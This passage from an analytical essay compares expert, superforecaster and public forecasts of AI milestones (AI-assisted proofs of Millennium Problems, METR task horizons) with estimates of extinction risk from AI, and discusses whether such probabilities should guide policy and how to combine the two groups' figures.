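The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used the easiest condition, and both proofs meet it. Its median expert gave a 60% chance, which earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). But Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of the experts had answered above 81%, which scores better than 0.04, and another quarter below 30%, which scores worse than 0.49. The median's score also understates how surprising the timing was. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, and the event happened in roughly the first year.

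The superforecasters' 10% comes from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, so its date is weak evidence. Still, mathematicians, AI researchers, superforecasters and OpenAI staff all underestimated how close AI was to solving these problems.

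Forecasts that depend on the prize itself will take longer to settle. *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute convenes a committee only after a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and stood for two years. The institute also hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work, according to its president, quoted in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026).

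### Coding, research papers and METR's measure

Other milestones in the AI Impacts survey are harder to check. One was for AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that top mathematics journals would publish, and to think of the theorems itself. OpenAI's release of 706 significant results at once in October 2026 seems routine enough, but there is less evidence that AI thinks of the theorems itself. In August, Anthropic described a new result that Claude found as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and offered to write up as a paper. That is one clear example, but the milestone requires AI to do this routinely.

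For coding, the survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a complete website with payment handling from a specification, without further help. The best available check is METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI completes with at least 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. A laboratory with a year to prepare such a model could very probably get it to build the website.

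Respondents expected AI to need more than ten years to replicate a machine-learning paper, and METR's figure is less useful for judging this forecast. The AI must repeat a study from a leading conference, without further human input, to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers check published results. It would be surprising if a laboratory whose agents solved Navier–Stokes couldn't achieve this within a year. But that is an inference from a different kind of task, and a fair test would need a random sample of papers, including some whose results can't be reproduced.

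The METR result can also be compared with LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Mythos passed the public's figure with more than seven months to go, and a result 13% higher would have passed the superforecasters' too. The superforecasters' forecast was slightly higher than the experts', whereas in the XPT the experts' forecasts were higher, so the groups' records in 2022 may be a poor guide to their forecasts now.

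Checks like these are biased towards early arrivals, because in 2026 a milestone forecast for 2035 can't be late yet. Even good forecasts should produce some early arrivals, since about half of all events should happen before the date given for an even chance. The survey put 33 of its 39 tasks within ten years, so most of them can't be fairly judged until 2033. The mathematics forecasts, however, were so far off that the error is already clear.

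### Accuracy and fear of extinction

If accurate and inaccurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, that would be a reason to trust the accurate ones more. The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

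This means neither worried experts nor sceptics can claim that the more accurate forecasters share their view. It also doesn't support the hint from the tournament's reciprocal scoring that better judges are less worried. In that scoring, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk.

But a real link could exist and not show up. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant. A score on 38 questions is also partly luck, which weakens any correlation. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the observed correlation would be half the true one (the square root of a quarter). A true correlation of 0.25 would then appear as about 0.125, and researchers would probably miss it. The participants' similar overall accuracy makes a link even harder to find.

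Short-range questions may also test the wrong skill. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions have clear terms and definite answers, while real problems are messier. For example, knowing that hydrogen prices fall slowly does little to help a forecaster judge whether an AI system would want to disobey its makers.

The XPT's next large batch of answers comes in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. It will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the accurate ones differ in their views of extinction. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, superforecasters will get a Brier score of 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he hasn't, superforecasters will do better, with 0.0001 against 0.0081, but the difference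 will hardly affect anyone's average.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle the danger

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but correcting that error would not raise their estimate of extinction risk to the AI experts' level. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave only a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, even assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. If AGI by 2070 were certain, their overall estimate would rise from roughly 0.13% to 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%.

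The Olympiad and Navier–Stokes tested only what AI can do, not its motives or how people would use and control it. More capable AI might even lower the risk if researchers used it to make other systems safer.

The argument has some merit, though. If AGI arrives 20 years earlier than people planned for, safety researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so the 1% estimate should probably rise. The superforecasters may also have underestimated progress because they tend to assume that the world will stay much as it is. That habit would lower their estimate of catastrophe too, so their mistake about progress is some reason to doubt both estimates. On climate technology, however, the same habit made superforecasters more accurate than experts.

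Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues in a comment quoted by Zvi that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything whose success a computer can test, including the improvement of AI itself. If so, the proof would be evidence of much faster progress to come. Understanding AI takes the possibility seriously but notes that the ability shown in the proof may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the pace, the claim that the resulting systems would be hostile to human life or careless of it needs a separate argument.

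### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is reliable enough to guide policy. Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's first report, so he doesn't object to forecasting as such. They start from the premise that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine.

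Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate risk from similar past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using well-tested physics and the record of smaller impacts, but there is no such theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on such a judgement makes it look more rigorous than it is.

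They also argue that good forecasters can't earn trust on this question through their record, because a record is weak evidence of skill with rare events. If humanity survives to 2100, an estimate of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will get 0.00001, a difference far too small to notice in anyone's average. Telling the two apart would take many comparable cases, and there is only one humanity to observe. Among 100 independent cases, a true risk of 3% would produce at least one disaster 95% of the time, and a true risk of 0.38% would do so 32% of the time.

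They advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Stronger defences against cyberattacks are an example, since they help against human criminals too.

One reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely the danger is. A government that lets companies train any system they like is acting as if the danger were small, and one that halts training is acting as if it were large. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice covers the many policies that cost little or have other benefits. It doesn't help with an expensive policy, such as a long international halt, because whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability of the danger.

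Another reply is that a rough number can be good enough for a decision. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, in a world of eight billion people:

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts in the XPT) | 24 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in the XPT) | 3 million |
| 1 in 30 million (the public, after seeing examples of known odds) | 27 |

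Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ eightfold, but for most measures either estimate would lead to the same decision. The reply works only if we can rule out figures like the one in the last row. Superforecasters evidently do, but Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is also just judgement, and nothing in the forecasting record contradicts them.

Refusing to use numbers doesn't improve the underlying judgements. A minister who hears that "some experts" think a loss of control is likely gets the same opinions in a vaguer form, and can't see how far apart they are. Numbers also help people find the step in an argument where they disagree, as in the XPT, which had separate forecasts for the arrival of AGI and for its dangers.

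Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% can't support a precise comparison of costs and benefits. That doesn't mean governments should treat the risk as zero, and the two don't claim it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The tournaments would soon show who is best at predicting capabilities, which would improve one part of the risk estimate. But they would answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection only if the winners also proved better at predicting harm.

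### How to combine the two groups

A government that wants a single figure has to combine opinions. In the XPT, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median was also more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the formula that extended current trends.

The choice of method matters little when groups agree. On extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% and 29 AI experts a median of 3%, so it matters a great deal:

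| Method | Weight on the experts | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 117 people | One vote each | About 0.6% |
| Average of the two medians, weighted by number of people | 25% | 1.0% |
| Average of the two medians, weighted equally | 50% | 1.7% |
| Weighted by the average probability given to the four AI results | 72% | 2.3% |
| Weighted in the same way, but counting the four results as independent | 98% | 3.0% |

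The figure in the first row is approximate because it assumes that answers in both groups were equally spread out in relative terms, so that an answer of twice the median was as common as one of half the median. The figure is low because superforecasters outnumbered experts by three to one. That ratio depends on whom the organisers recruited, so it is not evidence of which group knows more.

The last two rows weight the groups by past accuracy. Both groups start with equal weights, and each group's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the four AI results count as one surprise, the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters give the experts a weight of 24.6 ÷ (24.6 + 9.7) = 72%. If they count as four independent surprises, multiplying the four probabilities together gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for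 the superforecasters. The experts then outweigh the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, which gives them a weight of 98%. The 72% weight is much easier to defend because the results weren't independent.

Even the 72% figure depends on which questions one scores. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which again gives equal weights and a result of 1.7%. Someone who looked only at hydrogen prices, where the superforecasters missed by $3 and the experts by $4, might weight the groups four to three in the superforecasters' favour and get 1.5%.

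Weighting forecasters by accuracy makes sense for predicting next year's benchmark scores, because the past questions closely resemble the new ones. Weighting extinction forecasts the same way assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well also judge catastrophe well, and the XPT found no sign of that. Equal weights are easier to justify, but only because nobody knows which group deserves more. They produce an estimate of 1.7%, which is more than four times the typical superforecaster's 0.38% and little more than half the typical expert's 3%, so a minister would learn more from seeing the two groups' estimates side by side.
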